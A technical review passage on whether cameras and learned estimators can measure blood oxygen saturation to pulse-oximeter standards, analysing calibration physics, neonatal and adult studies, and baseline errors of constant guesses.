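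Reviews of contactless methods describe a similar gap. Molinaro and colleagues call for further validation, and all nine SpO2 studies in their table used a pulse oximeter as the reference. The systematic review *Continuous monitoring of vital signs using cameras* reports small errors for SpO2 but lists SpO2 accuracy and tests on large and varied populations among the research gaps. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built a learned estimator themselves, describe the evidence of generalisation as "limited" in *Camera Measurement of Blood Oxygen Saturation* and note that many groups used data with little variation in oxygenation.

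Wuyart and colleagues also belong partly to this camp, although their survey makes the most confident claim that networks meet the tolerance. They write that the studies of AI methods they reviewed were based on normal saturations, in people without disease and outside emergencies, which is a good reason to doubt that claim. They also call CE or FDA validation "an absolute necessity". The claim is compatible with these limitations only if "tolerable error" means the size of the error alone.

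None of this counts against cameras in principle. Bubb and colleagues tested an in-ear sensor in a controlled desaturation study, and Kirszenblat and Edouard did the same with a neural-network watch. Both devices touch the skin, but their developers show that a manufacturer can put an unfamiliar sensor or a learned estimator through a demanding protocol. In *Contactless SpO2 with an RGB camera*, van Gastel and Verkruysse (2022) take a similar position on video. They find an ordinary colour camera attractive but risky, and want to control the measurement set-up. However, a system that works only under fixed lamps with a known camera lacks much of the convenience that makes a phone or webcam appealing.

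### The finger-clip standard is the wrong yardstick

The most sceptical reason for rejecting the standard is that ordinary video may not contain enough information to determine an absolute saturation value. Tarassenko and Greenhalgh concluded that measuring SpO2 with the smartphones of 2020 was "not physically possible". They criticised a Samsung phone's app because it apparently used a single red diode, and one wavelength cannot separate a change in saturation from a change in how much the arteries swell. A colour camera has three channels, but each covers a broad range of wavelengths. Tang and colleagues add that the camera's sensitivity to colour may be unknown and that the lighting in the room usually is.

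Tarassenko and Greenhalgh were writing about a finger pressed on the lens. If they were right, the problem should be worse for a face a metre away, where the pulse is weaker and the light uncontrolled. Yet Tarassenko had also co-written a 2015 paper with Guazzi and colleagues that used a colour camera to track changes in saturation without contact. The two positions are consistent if a camera can detect falling saturation without giving the correct percentage.

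Moço, Stuijk and de Haan (2018) describe a related difficulty in *Posture Effects on the Calibratability of Remote Pulse Oximetry in Visible Light*. Green light penetrates the skin less deeply than red, so the two colours sample different layers, and even lying down can make a reading less accurate. A standard based on a fixed calibration curve would then require a stable calibration that visible light cannot reliably provide.

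Other researchers want to use cameras for screening instead. *Remote Blood Oxygen Estimation From Videos Using Neural Networks* presents health screening and telehealth as applications for its method, which uses video of the hand. Physics World's *Smartphone camera could enable at home monitoring of blood oxygen levels* describes a neural network that estimates blood oxygen from a fingertip placed on a phone camera. Its error exceeded the FDA's 3.5 percent limit for reflectance sensors. Its developers suggested using it to screen for low oxygen, and calculated how well it classified people as below 92, 90 or 88 percent saturation.

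For that purpose, the relevant measures are sensitivity, the share of people with low saturation whom the device flags, and specificity, the share of the others whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose an estimator has no bias and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, so that it fails every Arms limit. How well it screens depends on where its developers set the alarm:

| Alarm when the display is below | Person at SaO2 86 flagged | Person at SaO2 97 flagged |
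|---|---|---|
| 94 | 95 percent | 27 percent |
| 92 | 88 percent | 16 percent |
| 90 | 79 percent | 8 percent |

If 20 of 1,000 people screened are at 86% saturation and the rest at 97%, an alarm set at 94% finds 19 of the 20 and also flags about 270 healthy people. That many false alarms could be acceptable if everyone flagged is then checked with a finger clip, and unacceptable if they are all sent to hospital. A sensible criterion therefore has to specify the threshold, the minimum sensitivity and the tolerable number of false alarms for a stated use.

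Screening criteria can be harder to meet than a limit on Arms. An estimator that always displayed 97 percent would have a very low Arms in a healthy population, but its sensitivity for SaO2 below 90 percent would be zero. Measuring sensitivity also requires enough people with SaO2 below 90 percent, and most camera datasets lack them.

Trend monitoring would need another test. A device that always reads 5 points too low fails an Arms limit of 4, but this fixed bias is harmless for tracking trends, because a patient's drop from 96 to 88 would still show as a fall of 8 points. The test would need to check whether the reading follows changes in the same person and stays steady when saturation does not change. The posture effect would be a serious problem, because a patient who lay down could appear to be getting worse or better.

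The weakness of separate criteria is that people may use the device for more than its developers intended. If a screening app displays "93 percent", a user will probably compare it with the same treatment range they would use for a clip oximeter's reading. Nassehi told Tarassenko that the DigiDoc app was for athletes and not for medical use, although its advertised accuracy was relative to a medical-grade oximeter. A camera approved only for screening would be safer if it displayed "low" or "not low" instead of a percentage.

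### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is over whether the camera detects a signal from blood oxygen. Researchers who compare camera errors with ISO's limit tend to treat a low error as evidence that it does. Sceptics can reply that a network may achieve the same error using breathing, heart rate or the typical saturation of its volunteers. Settling this requires evidence about how light from the skin changes with arterial saturation when those other cues do not predict it.

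Even a real signal could be too weak or too unstable to be useful. Wuyart and colleagues' optimism depends on whether errors stay low in hypoxaemia, in people the network has not seen, and with new cameras. The case for screening depends on this too, because screening needs good performance in the patients whom most studies leave out. Arterial samples with saturations between 70 and 100 percent would do much to resolve the dispute between those who think cameras already pass and those who think nobody has tested them properly.

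Even an accurate contactless estimator might not legally qualify as a pulse oximeter, because conformity means meeting every requirement of the standard, including any that assume a sensor on the body. If those requirements exclude cameras, a camera-based device would not conform even with an Arms of 1, and its manufacturer would need another route to approval, possibly with different criteria.

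## Whether a camera can pick up arterial oxygen saturation

A learned estimator may lower its error by following breathing or heart rate, so its accuracy alone does not show that video of a face carries information about arterial oxygen. Older camera methods give a cleaner test. They measure the pulse in two or three colour bands, form a ratio of ratios (R) and convert it to SpO2 with a calibration curve, so a volunteer's faster heartbeat does not directly change the result. If R follows saturation when volunteers are short of oxygen, the light must carry some of the information. Researchers have found that R does follow saturation, but how well depends heavily on the lamp and on which colours the camera records.

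### A pulse of a few parts in a thousand

The pulsating part makes up 1 or 2 percent of the light a finger clip measures, but a much smaller share of the light a camera measures. Verkruysse and colleagues at Philips, who claimed in 2016 that one calibration could serve many people, filmed volunteers' foreheads in red and infrared. The infrared pulse was between about 0.09 and 0.46 percent of the steady light, depending on the person.

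Many cameras store brightness in only 256 steps, including the three used to film volunteers' faces in *New principle for measuring arterial blood oxygenation, enabling motion-robust remote monitoring* (van Gastel, Stuijk and de Haan, 2016). If a patch of skin registers at step 150, a pulse that changes its brightness by 0.2 percent amounts to 0.3 of a step, which a single pixel cannot record. Software can recover the pulse by averaging thousands of pixels. Random noise makes some of them round up and others round down, so the average shifts by 0.3 of a step. Averaging 10,000 pixels also reduces their independent noise a hundredfold.

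Averaging pixels does not reduce disturbances that affect all of them at once. If a volunteer tilts their head and the forehead receives 1 percent less light, the change is five times the size of a 0.2 percent pulse signal.

The calibration formula shows what such errors cost. Write p for the relative pulse at one wavelength (its pulsating part divided by its steady part), so that R is p_red divided by p_IR. If the red pulse is wrong by a small amount e, the textbook line SpO2 = 110 − 25R gives an error of

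$$\Delta SpO_2 = -25\,\Delta R = -\frac{25\,e}{p_{IR}}$$

Because p_IR is in the denominator, the same measurement error does more damage when the pulse is weak. The table assumes that the red pulse is wrong by 0.02 percent of the red light, or two parts in 10,000:

| Source of the signal | Infrared pulse | Error in SpO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finger clip | 2 percent | 0.25 points |
| Camera, person with the strongest pulse | 0.46 percent | 1.1 points |
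| Camera, pulse of 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 2.5 points |
| Camera, person with the weakest pulse | 0.09 percent | 5.6 points |

A camera needs its own calibration curve, so these figures are only a guide to size. Still, an error too small to notice with a clip-on oximeter could equal the whole 4 percent tolerance for some people when measured by camera.

The first attempts to measure oxygen saturation with a camera failed because the signals were too noisy. According to *Noncontact Sensing of Contagion*, a 2021 review, Wieringa and colleagues built a camera with a ring of lamps at 660, 810 and 940 nanometres but reported no saturation values because the pulse signals were too poor. Humphreys and colleagues then filmed ten volunteers under lamps at 760 and 880 nanometres, but their signals were also too noisy for an accurate measurement.

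### Broad colours under an unknown lamp

A better sensor would reduce the noise, but ordinary colour cameras have another problem. Each of their red, green and blue channels collects light across a wide band, and the bands overlap. The relative pulse differs from one wavelength to the next, so a channel records a weighted average:

$$p_{channel} = \frac{\int L(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,C(\lambda)\,p(\lambda)\,d\lambda}{\int L(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,C(\lambda)\,d\lambda}$$

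Here L is the lamp's output at wavelength λ, S is the share of light the skin returns, and C is the channel's sensitivity. A different lamp or phone, or darker skin, changes the weights and therefore R, even if the blood stays the same.

A rough example shows how much this could matter. The pulse is stronger in green light than in red, and in a typical pattern that Wuyart and colleagues show, the green channel's relative pulse is more than twice the red's. Suppose the pulse is 0.10 percent in pure red light and 0.30 percent in green. If 5 percent of the light in the red channel is green, the channel records 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.11 percent. If a greener lamp raises that share to 15 percent, the channel records 0.13 percent. Assuming the other channel is unaffected, R rises by 18 percent, which is a change of 4.5 points of SpO2 near R = 1 on the textbook line.

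A narrow optical filter removes most of the problem. p(λ) is nearly constant within a narrow band, so it can be taken out of the integral, and the lamp, skin and sensitivity terms then cancel. Van Gastel, Stuijk and de Haan expect such filters to make the result almost independent of the lamp's spectrum.

The spectral characteristics of the light source and sensor affect accuracy even in pulse oximeters, which supply their own light. *Source–Detector Spectral Pairing-Related Inaccuracies in Pulse Oximetry* reports that ignoring these characteristics produced errors of up to 8 percent at saturations between 90 and 100 percent. An engineer can correct for them using the component datasheets, but a webcam relies on room lighting, for which no datasheet is available.

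Phones add another distortion because they adjust pictures to look attractive. *A calibration method for smartphone camera photophlethysmography* (Xuan, Barry and colleagues, 2023) attributes the distortion mainly to the sensor's threshold and to tone mapping, the curve that converts recorded light into displayed brightness. Tone mapping rescales the relative pulse by a factor that depends on how bright the channel is. If the factor is 0.5 for a bright red channel and 0.6 for a darker blue one, R comes out 17 percent too low. Correcting for both effects, with suitable camera settings, made measurements up to 74 percent more accurate than the phones' default settings did. The study covered pulse measurement with phone cameras in general and tested four models, so it shows that the distortion can be corrected when the phone is known, but it does not solve the problem of the unknown lamp.

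### Shallow light and cold skin

Red and green light reach different depths in the skin, and therefore different vessels. Green light, and especially blue, reaches only the shallow layers, where most of the vessels are capillaries, while red and infrared light reach the arterioles, the small arteries further down. Capillaries and arterioles may react differently when the room cools or the person moves.

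Van Gastel and colleagues explain that capillaries lie close to the surface and follow the temperature of the surroundings, whereas arterioles stay near body temperature. Cold also narrows the vessels in the skin, which weakens the pulse. If it weakens the green pulse more than the red one, R rises and the camera shows a drop in saturation that has not happened. Another drawback of blue light is glare, which is light that bounces off the skin without entering it. Glare adds to the steady part of the signal but carries no pulse.

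Moço and Verkruysse (2021) measured how large these effects are. They filmed the faces of 46 healthy adults in bands centred on 580 nanometres (green), 675 (red) and 840 (near infrared), and used contact oximeters as the reference. Red and green light yielded a calibration curve between 85 and 100 percent saturation, with a root mean square error of 2.9 points, worse than for red and near infrared in the same study. When they cooled people with normal saturation from 21 °C to below 15 °C, the red-green estimate fell by 1.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). Readings from the cheeks were 3.6 points lower than those from the forehead.

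Those shifts are large compared with the treatment ranges. If hair covers a patient's forehead and the software uses the cheeks instead, a saturation of 97 could appear as 93, below the usual target for oxygen. The study's conditions were also fairly favorable to visible light, since its green and red bands were presumably narrower than a webcam's.

Red and near infrared were less affected by cold. Verkruysse and colleagues cooled three volunteers from 23 °C to 7 °C and found a calibration error of 0.1 ± 1.3 points. Three people is a very small sample, but the cooling was also more severe.

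Some uncertainty remains about what a camera records at any wavelength. The ratio of ratios assumes that the pulsation comes from arterial blood. Kamshilin and colleagues proposed instead that the beating arteries squeeze the surrounding tissue and change how it absorbs and scatters light. Moço and colleagues countered that small skin movements could explain the observations behind that theory. *What Remote PPG Oximetry Tells Us about Pulsatile Volume?* describes the method's strict foundations as not well established. The calibration curve is empirical, as it is for the finger clip, and if the source of the signal is uncertain, only tests on people can show when the curve will stop working.

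### Calibrating red against near infrared

The strongest evidence that cameras can measure arterial saturation comes from the Philips calibration study. Verkruysse and colleagues filmed 41 healthy adults at 660 and 840 nanometres under normal oxygen, lowered oxygen or cold conditions, and compared R with readings from four contact probes. They fitted a single curve to artefact-free data from 26 of the volunteers. Between about 83 and 100 percent saturation, the root mean square error was 1.15 percentage points, with an upper 99 percent confidence limit of 1.65.

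That result covers less than ISO's measure. It includes lasting differences between people, such as those visible over ten minutes, but not errors that vary from moment to moment, which Verkruysse and colleagues say must be added. Their first illustration, on 40 people including six with dark skin, gave 2.54.

The reference readings came from contact probes, so the probes' own error against blood belongs in the total. If that error is 2 points, the formula for combining the two errors raises 2.54 to 3.2, which is within the old limit of 4 but above a limit of 3. The average of four probes may well have an error smaller than 2 points. The saturation range also stops at 83 percent, so it leaves out the hardest part of ISO's test, which lies below that level.

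Even so, the study shows that one calibration curve can fit forehead measurements from many people. This had been uncertain because a camera collects light that has travelled a shorter, shallower path than the light a clip-on oximeter collects.

Verkruysse and colleagues named weak signals and movement as the critical remaining challenges. Van Gastel, Stuijk and de Haan worked on the second. Head movement changes the brightness of all channels by the same proportion, which pushes R towards 1 and makes the reading collapse. Their method avoids measuring each channel's pulse separately. It relies on the fact that each saturation level has its own pattern of relative pulse strengths across three wavelengths, and it looks for the pattern that fits the recording best:

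1. Take a candidate saturation s and look up its expected pattern, a vector P(s) with one entry per wavelength.
2. Calculate the weights that combine the three brightness signals into a single pulse signal consistent with that pattern.
3. Score how clearly the heartbeat stands out from the noise in the combined signal.
4. Repeat for the other candidates and report the saturation with the best score.

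In symbols, with the normalised signals in the rows of a matrix C and a scaling constant k,

$$SpO_2 = \arg\max_s\ \mathrm{SNR}\!\left(k\,P(s)\,(CC^T)^{-1}C\right)$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A wrong pattern lets movement leak into the pulse signal, and the score drops. Noise lowers the score of every candidate, but the best one usually stays the best.

The test involved four healthy volunteers with light to dark skin, using cameras filtered to 760, 800 and 840 nanometres and a finger oximeter as the reference. The volunteers held their breath to lower their saturation to as little as 80 percent, first while keeping still and then while moving their heads.

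| | Ratio of ratios | Pattern method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, head still | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute error, head moving | 24.2 | 2.03 |
| Bias, head moving | −21.4 | −1.13 |
| Readings within 4 points, head moving | 13 percent | 86 percent |

The improvement with movement is very large, though four people are too few to establish a calibration. Van Gastel and colleagues treat ISO's 4 percent limit on Arms as a limit on single readings. If the errors were normally distributed without bias, having 86 percent of them within 4 points would correspond to an Arms of about 2.7, again relative to a finger oximeter.

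Breath-holding makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a quick fall in saturation appears later at the finger than at the head. The delay averaged about 15 seconds when researchers compared finger and ear. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the delay in the finger reference.

With this method, the pulse also becomes harder to distinguish from movement at low saturations, which matter most. Movement changes the signal equally at all three wavelengths. As saturation falls, the pulse grows at 760 nanometres and shrinks at 840, so its strengths at the three wavelengths become more alike. Replacing 760 nanometres with visible red at 675 cut the error during movement from 1.98 to 1.40 points in one recording, but the problem remained.

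### Ordinary colour cameras

Without an infrared channel, a camera gets nearly all its information about saturation from red light. The pulse in green and blue light changes only slightly with saturation, so these channels serve mainly as a steady reference for the red pulse. In the finger-clip example at the start of this report, R rose from 0.6 to 0.9. If the infrared pulse had stayed at 0.020 instead of falling, R would have reached only 0.81. The same fall in saturation would then change R by 0.21 instead of 0.3, and an error of 0.04 in R would shift the saturation estimate by 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.

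The Oxford study by Guazzi and colleagues (2015) shows that a camera can still pick up some signal. They placed a colour camera about 1.5 metres from each of five healthy volunteers with light to medium skin and varied the volunteers' saturation between 80 and 100 percent in a purpose-built chamber, for 40 minutes each. Their software, Sophia, calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for many small areas of the picture and kept the areas with the highest ratios. The median coefficient of determination, the share of the variation in the oximeter's readings that the camera accounted for, was 0.85.

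R² measures only how well the camera tracks saturation within one volunteer, not whether the same line fits another volunteer. If the saturations were spread evenly from 80 to 100, an R² of 0.85 would leave a scatter of about 2.2 points around that volunteer's best-fit line. Van Gastel and colleagues also doubted the choice of red and blue, because glare in the blue channel probably corrupted the measurements and jeopardised calibration.

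van Gastel and Verkruysse came closer to a usable product by changing the set-up. They added cheap off-the-shelf parts to a colour camera to reduce its main risks, and determined the calibration in a hypoxia laboratory at saturations from 70 to 100 percent, the full range that ISO's method covers. In a second study on volunteers, they tried the calibrated camera in several spot-check situations. The error stayed below 4 points when people were seated, with or without a head support and with or without ambient light.

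Testing a fixed calibration in a separate study is the right design, and few camera papers do it. But the 70 to 100 percent range comes from the calibration study. Unless the volunteers in the second study also had low oxygen saturation, its error applies only to people with normal saturation, for whom almost any sensible estimator does well. The same caution applies to a red-green method that Wuyart and colleagues describe, in which Sun and colleagues lit the back of the hand with an iPhone's flash. Its readings differed from a pulse oximeter's by about 2 percentage points overall.

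### Seven infants in Cambridge

Preterm infants have the most to gain from a contactless oximeter, because adhesive sensors can injure their skin. For *Continuous non-contact vital sign monitoring of neonates in intensive care units* (2025), Ruhrberg Estévez, Grafton and colleagues fixed a $399 Microsoft camera to the incubator lid at a Cambridge hospital. The camera records colour and measures distance with its own infrared laser. They recorded each infant for about an hour and had usable saturation data for seven.

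They tried four existing methods on the same recordings. One compared red with infrared, and another compared red with blue. A third, from *Non-Contact Oxygen Saturation Measurement Using YCgCr Color Space with an RGB Camera* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2021), converts the colours to brightness plus a green and a red difference signal. Kim's team had developed it on ten healthy young adults. The fourth used a model of light in the skin and needed no calibration. The root mean square errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

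| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Root mean square error | Within 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and infrared | 3.37 | 15.89 | 3.99 | 84 percent |
| Green and red differences (YCgCr) | 3.27 | 22.53 | 4.75 | 74 percent |
| Red and blue | 8.93 | 123.11 | 11.1 | 41 percent |
| Calibration-free | 9.49 | 190.33 | 13.8 | 47 percent |

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues write that the infrared result, a mean squared error of 15.89, complies with UK regulations, which they give as a mean squared error below 16. That threshold is the square of the old ISO limit of 4. The result passes by 0.11, or about 0.01 points after taking square roots. It is far above 9, the highest mean squared error allowed under a limit of 3.

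A margin that small means little with seven infants. If the mean squared error varies between infants with a standard deviation of half its average, the 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs from about 8.5 to 23, or a root mean square error between 2.9 and 4.8. Another seven infants could easily have produced a clear pass or a clear failure.

The reference was an ordinary clip-on oximeter. If its error against blood were 2 points, the combined error would be about 4.5 points. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that full validation would need blood samples, but explain that sampling is highly invasive and gives only occasional values. They had to shield the clip with a phototherapy mask because the camera's infrared light interfered with it.

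Some of their processing probably made the errors smaller. They removed 30-second stretches by hand wherever the clip's signal looked unreliable. That is reasonable, since the camera can't be judged against a bad reference. But clips often fail when an infant moves, which also causes trouble for a camera, so the remaining data likely come from calmer periods than a normal hour in an incubator. They also limited the camera's estimates to between 70 and 100 percent and smoothed both the camera's and the clip's values. Smoothing hides brief errors and could also hide a brief drop in oxygen.

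The calibration is a further weakness. The study calculated saturation by linear regression and does not describe a separate group of infants for fitting the line. If the same seven infants were used for fitting and testing, the reported errors are too low. Comparing the error with the limit also means little without knowing how much the infants' saturation varied. A device that always displayed the group's average would have a mean squared error equal to the variance of the reference readings, which would be 16 if their standard deviation were 4 points.

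Even a perfect score would not have been enough to meet the standard, because the infants did not go through a controlled desaturation study, and no ethics committee would let researchers lower a preterm infant's oxygen for a test.

The comparison between methods is more useful than the comparison with the limit. All four were tested on the same infants, in the same light and against the same reference, so those weaknesses affected them similarly. Using infrared instead of blue reduced the root mean square error from 11.1 to 4.0. The YCgCr method, which needs only a colour camera, had the smallest mean absolute error but more large errors.

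The oxygen estimates depend on colour, so they became inaccurate in very dim light and under the blue lamps used to treat jaundice. The skin-detection software also found no skin in those conditions, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest using this failure as a warning that the reading is unreliable.

### The case for infrared and a known lamp

Red with near infrared is the better choice on physical grounds. The pulse at the two wavelengths moves in opposite directions as saturation falls, both wavelengths reach the deeper vessels, and the reading depends less on temperature. The pair also did better in the two direct comparisons, in Moço and Verkruysse's adults and the Cambridge infants.

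The design improves further if the device has its own light or narrow filters, because the lamp's colour is then known. The camera system in *Investigation of a Camera-Based Contactless Pulse Oximeter with Time-Division Multiplex Illumination* (2024) switches rapidly between lamps at 660, 810 and 940 nanometres. It agreed well with a conventional oximeter on an anaesthetised piglet that lay still. Movement, pigmentation, poor circulation and room light still caused errors, and the system had not been clinically calibrated because of the cost and effort.

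Using infrared alone would let a camera work in the dark beside a sleeping patient. Van Gastel, Verkruysse and de Haan tested this in *Data-driven calibration estimation for robust remote pulse-oximetry*, and according to Wuyart and colleagues, the error was only 0.29 points higher than with red and infrared together. However, according to *Calibration-Free Pulse Oximetry Based on Two Wavelengths in the Infrared*, neighbouring wavelengths have such similar absorption values that a tiny error in R has a large effect on SpO2.

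The drawback of all these designs is the hardware. Van Gastel and Verkruysse say the lack of a suitable red and near-infrared camera has held back products. A colour camera with a few added parts is a reasonable compromise for a fixed station where people sit in front of a known lamp.

The case for measuring arterial oxygen saturation is weakest for an unmodified webcam or phone in ordinary room light. The relative pulses in the camera's three colour channels depend on saturation, but also on the lamp, the skin's pigment and temperature, and the camera's filters. Different combinations of these can produce the same three relative pulses, and no calibration curve can tell those combinations apart, however many parameters it has. A network could do better only if the video contains other clues, such as an object of known colour. When Tang and colleagues used a colour reference card in the picture,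 their network's mean absolute error on an unfamiliar dataset fell from 3.60 to 3.17 points.

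## Whether learned estimators stay within the tolerance

Most published learned estimators have errors below 4 points, and several have errors below 2. But most of those errors were measured in healthy people whose saturation hardly changed, and the reference was a finger clip, not arterial blood. In the few studies that covered a wider range of saturations, errors ranged from a little over 3 points to almost 6.

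### Three networks and what they take in

The 2021 hand-video network in *Remote Blood Oxygen Estimation From Videos Using Neural Networks* has the simplest input. Software finds the skin in a phone video of a hand resting on a table and averages the red, green and blue values of the skin pixels in each frame, so ten seconds of video become three series of 300 numbers. The convolutional network slides small filters along each series to detect recurring shapes, such as a heartbeat, and estimates one saturation value from them. The researchers built three versions, with 12,000, 34,000 and 307,000 parameters.

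Fourteen volunteers aged 21 to 30 breathed normally, exhaled fully and held their breath for 30 to 40 seconds, repeating this cycle three times in each recording. A finger clip supplied the saturation values for training. The team trained a network on 13 volunteers and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every volunteer to see how well the method worked on new people.

Akamatsu, Onishi and Imaoka (2022), in *Blood Oxygen Saturation Estimation from Facial Video via DC and AC Components*, filmed 50 adults' faces with a webcam during similar breath-holds. Their software divides the face below the eyes into 224 blocks and records each block's colour in every frame, turning ten seconds of video into a map with one row per block and one column per frame. Filters split the map into slow changes and changes at the speed of a heartbeat, which are the steady and pulsating parts that the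 ratio of ratios uses. Two networks process one part each, exchange intermediate results and learn to combine the parts into ten saturation values, one per second. The team trained on 40 people, tested on the other ten, and rotated the split until everyone had been in the test group.

*VideoPulse* (Dewagiri, Anuradha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for newborns that works directly on the images. It crops the face to 128 by 128 pixels and feeds the network the changes between consecutive frames over two seconds, about four heartbeats at the infants' average rate of 114 a minute. The team trained the network on NBHR, a public dataset of 257 newborns, then froze its first two layers and retrained the rest on some of the 52 infants they had filmed in a maternity ward. They kept other infants for the test. A pulse oximeter supplied the reference values.

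All three use ordinary colour video. *Leveraging 3D convolutional neural network and 3D visible-near-infrared multimodal imaging* describes a contactless network that also uses near-infrared images, which is the better choice optically.

Healthy people supply many readings near 100 percent and few low ones, so a network can reach a low average error even if it estimates low saturations badly. Dewagiri's team gave rare saturations more weight in training, which lowered the root mean square error on NBHR from 2.74 to 2.30. Adding a copy of each clip played backwards lowered it to 2.20. Tang and colleagues also used a weighted error, multiplying each squared error by 1 − (average saturation / 100). This weight is 0.02 at an average of 98 percent and 0.15 at 85 percent, so it favours accuracy at low saturations, although they describe it as favouring accuracy at high ones.

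### The error of a constant guess

An estimator that ignores the video and always displays the same number c can also have a low error. If the reference readings have mean m and standard deviation s, its root mean square error is

$$E = \sqrt{s^2 + (m - c)^2}$$

The constant guess with the lowest root-mean-square error is the mean, and that error equals the standard deviation of the readings, s. For readings spread evenly over a range of width w, s is w/√12 and the mean absolute error is w/4.

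| Readings spread evenly over | Best guess | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 percent | 97.5 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 85–100 percent | 92.5 | 4.3 | 3.75 |
| 70–100 percent | 85 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

An error of 1.4 percentage points would be excellent for volunteers whose oxygen saturation ranged from 70 to 100 percent, but it may not show that an estimator works if it was measured in healthy people at rest, because their saturation varies so little.

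PURE, a public collection of 60 one-minute videos of ten people, shows the problem. Álvarez Casado, Sharifipour and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System*, report that the reference saturations in PURE average 97.1 percent with a standard deviation of 1.7. Within a single recording, the typical standard deviation is only 0.3. Displaying 98 percent for everyone in the collection would give an error of about 1.9 points. Álvarez Casado and colleagues make the same point and say that a meaningful validation needs induced low oxygen and arterial samples.

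Their own estimator, which is not learned, had a mean absolute error of 1.29 on PURE. A constant guess of 97 would have an error of about 1.4 if the readings were normally distributed. The estimator subtracts twice a weighted ratio of the green pulse to the red pulse from 100, using constants that the team had not calibrated. The ratio averaged about 1.1 and would have to reach 5 for the estimate to fall to 90. Since the red pulse grows as saturation falls, the formula as printed should raise the estimate when a patient gets worse. The estimates followed differences between recordings to some extent (correlation 0.41), but the correlation within recordings was −0.03.

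Dewagiri's team also trained their network on PURE and report an error of 0.96. They tested it on 20 percent of the participants, which is two people, so the result depends heavily on who those two were. For comparison they trained two other designs, which had errors of 18.43 and 26.80. Guessing a constant value would have given roughly a tenth of the error of either. One of the two is the face-map design of Cheng, So and their co-authors, who had reported an error of 1.71 on a different public dataset. The gap is probably due more to the retraining than to the design.

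A device can pass the standard's numerical limit and still do worse than a constant guess. Ramírez, Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, tested a wristband that touches the skin and calculates saturation from red and infrared light, without machine learning. The root mean square error was 2.61 in volunteers at rest and 3.77 after a 100-metre run, both inside the old limit of 4. Every reference reading was 94 percent or higher, so a constant guess of 97 would have been off by at most 3 points, less than the wristband's error after the run. They write that the result "does not constitute conformity", because the standard requires controlled desaturation from 100 to 70 percent.

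The reference readings had a standard deviation of 1.35 at rest and 0.88 after the run. A constant estimate of 98 would therefore have been about twice as accurate as the device at rest and about four times as accurate after exercise. Five of the 20 device readings after exercise were off by 5 points or more, including one that was 9 points too low.

Breath-holding widens the range somewhat. *Remote Blood Oxygen Estimation From Videos Using Neural Networks* compares its networks with an ordinary ratio-of-ratios method on people left out of training. The table gives the median results over the volunteers for the 34,000-constant network, which did best on new people.

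| Method | Side of the hand filmed | Correlation with the clip | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Palm | 0.46 | 2.32 |
| Network | Back | 0.33 | 3.07 |
| Ratio of ratios | Palm | 0.01 | 2.43 |
| Ratio of ratios | Back | 0.05 | 2.44 |

The ratio-of-ratios method barely tracked the volunteers' saturation, yet it had a smaller error than the network on the back of the hand. The researchers attribute this to the method displaying a nearly constant value in the middle of the range. They also note that models trained separately on each volunteer had errors within the 4 percent that the standard allows. The ratio-of-ratios method's errors were also within that limit, despite its poor tracking.

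Correlation is therefore the more informative figure here, and it also shows how much a network could possibly gain. If estimates have a correlation r with the reference, the lowest error that any rescaling of them can reach is

$$E_{min} = s\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Akamatsu and colleagues' network reached an average correlation of about 0.5 within each person's recording, against 0.17 for the ratio of ratios. With a correlation of 0.5, even ideal rescaling would leave an error only 13 percent smaller than that from always displaying each volunteer's average (√(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87). The measured errors were 1.40 for the network and 1.66 for the ratio of ratios, both far below the tolerance of 4. But the researchers scaled their saturation values to the range from 85 to 100 percent, and some volunteers' saturation did not drop at all during some of the breath-holds.

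The result for newborns is stronger. Dewagiri's team filmed infants whose saturations ranged from 87 to 99 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.80 points. On infants kept out of training, the network's root mean square error was 2.18 points, which is better than a constant guess would achieve if those infants varied as much as the whole group. The correlation was 0.93. With that correlation and spread, ideal linear rescaling would reduce the error to about 1 point, which suggests that much of the error came from an offset or a wrong slope.

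Part of the correlation may come from the newborns' movement. Dewagiri and colleagues acknowledge that movement may have corrupted the oximeter readings. If it made some of them too low, a network that detects movement in the video could reproduce those readings without measuring oxygen. The team removed clips in which the heart rate jumped by more than 15 beats a minute, which should have caught some of these cases but not necessarily all.

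They also compare their mean absolute error on NBHR, 1.69, with errors of 3.17 to 3.41 from an earlier camera trial on 22 infants in intensive care. That comparison doesn't show which system is better without the spread of saturation in both groups. Saturation probably varies more among infants in intensive care than among newborns on an ordinary ward.

### A network that needs only one frame

Tang's team tested its own learned estimator on three sets of recordings of volunteers who were short of oxygen. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, 71 people sat for nine minutes wearing a mask in which the pressure fell to 0.6 atmospheres, about the air pressure at an altitude of 4,000 metres. In Tokyo, 15 people breathed air with 11 percent oxygen for four minutes while a camera filmed their foreheads from 34 centimetres away. Five people did the same with the camera far enough back to film the whole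 face.

This network's input is a single frame of forehead skin and a picture of a colour chart, so unlike the three networks above, it does not use a pulse signal. The method relies on skin changing colour slightly when the blood in it loses oxygen, and on a model of light in tissue that can convert the colour into concentrations of haemoglobin with and without oxygen.

A network that looks at a single frame has the advantage that it cannot count heartbeats or breaths, so if it follows saturation, it must be using the appearance of the skin. But the steady colour of skin comes from blood in the veins and capillaries as well as the arteries. Tissue saturation can fall because blood is flowing slowly through cold skin, even when SaO2 has not changed. Laboratory tests on healthy volunteers breathing low-oxygen air would not reveal that error, because their arterial and tissue saturation fall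 together.

The comparison method in the study needs a careful look. Tang and colleagues describe it as signal processing, but it takes no video. It starts from saturation values in the training set and adjusts them to the test person with two constants, so it amounts to a guess at typical saturation. Both methods then use per-person calibration. For the network, with y as its raw output,

$$SpO_2 = \beta + \alpha y$$

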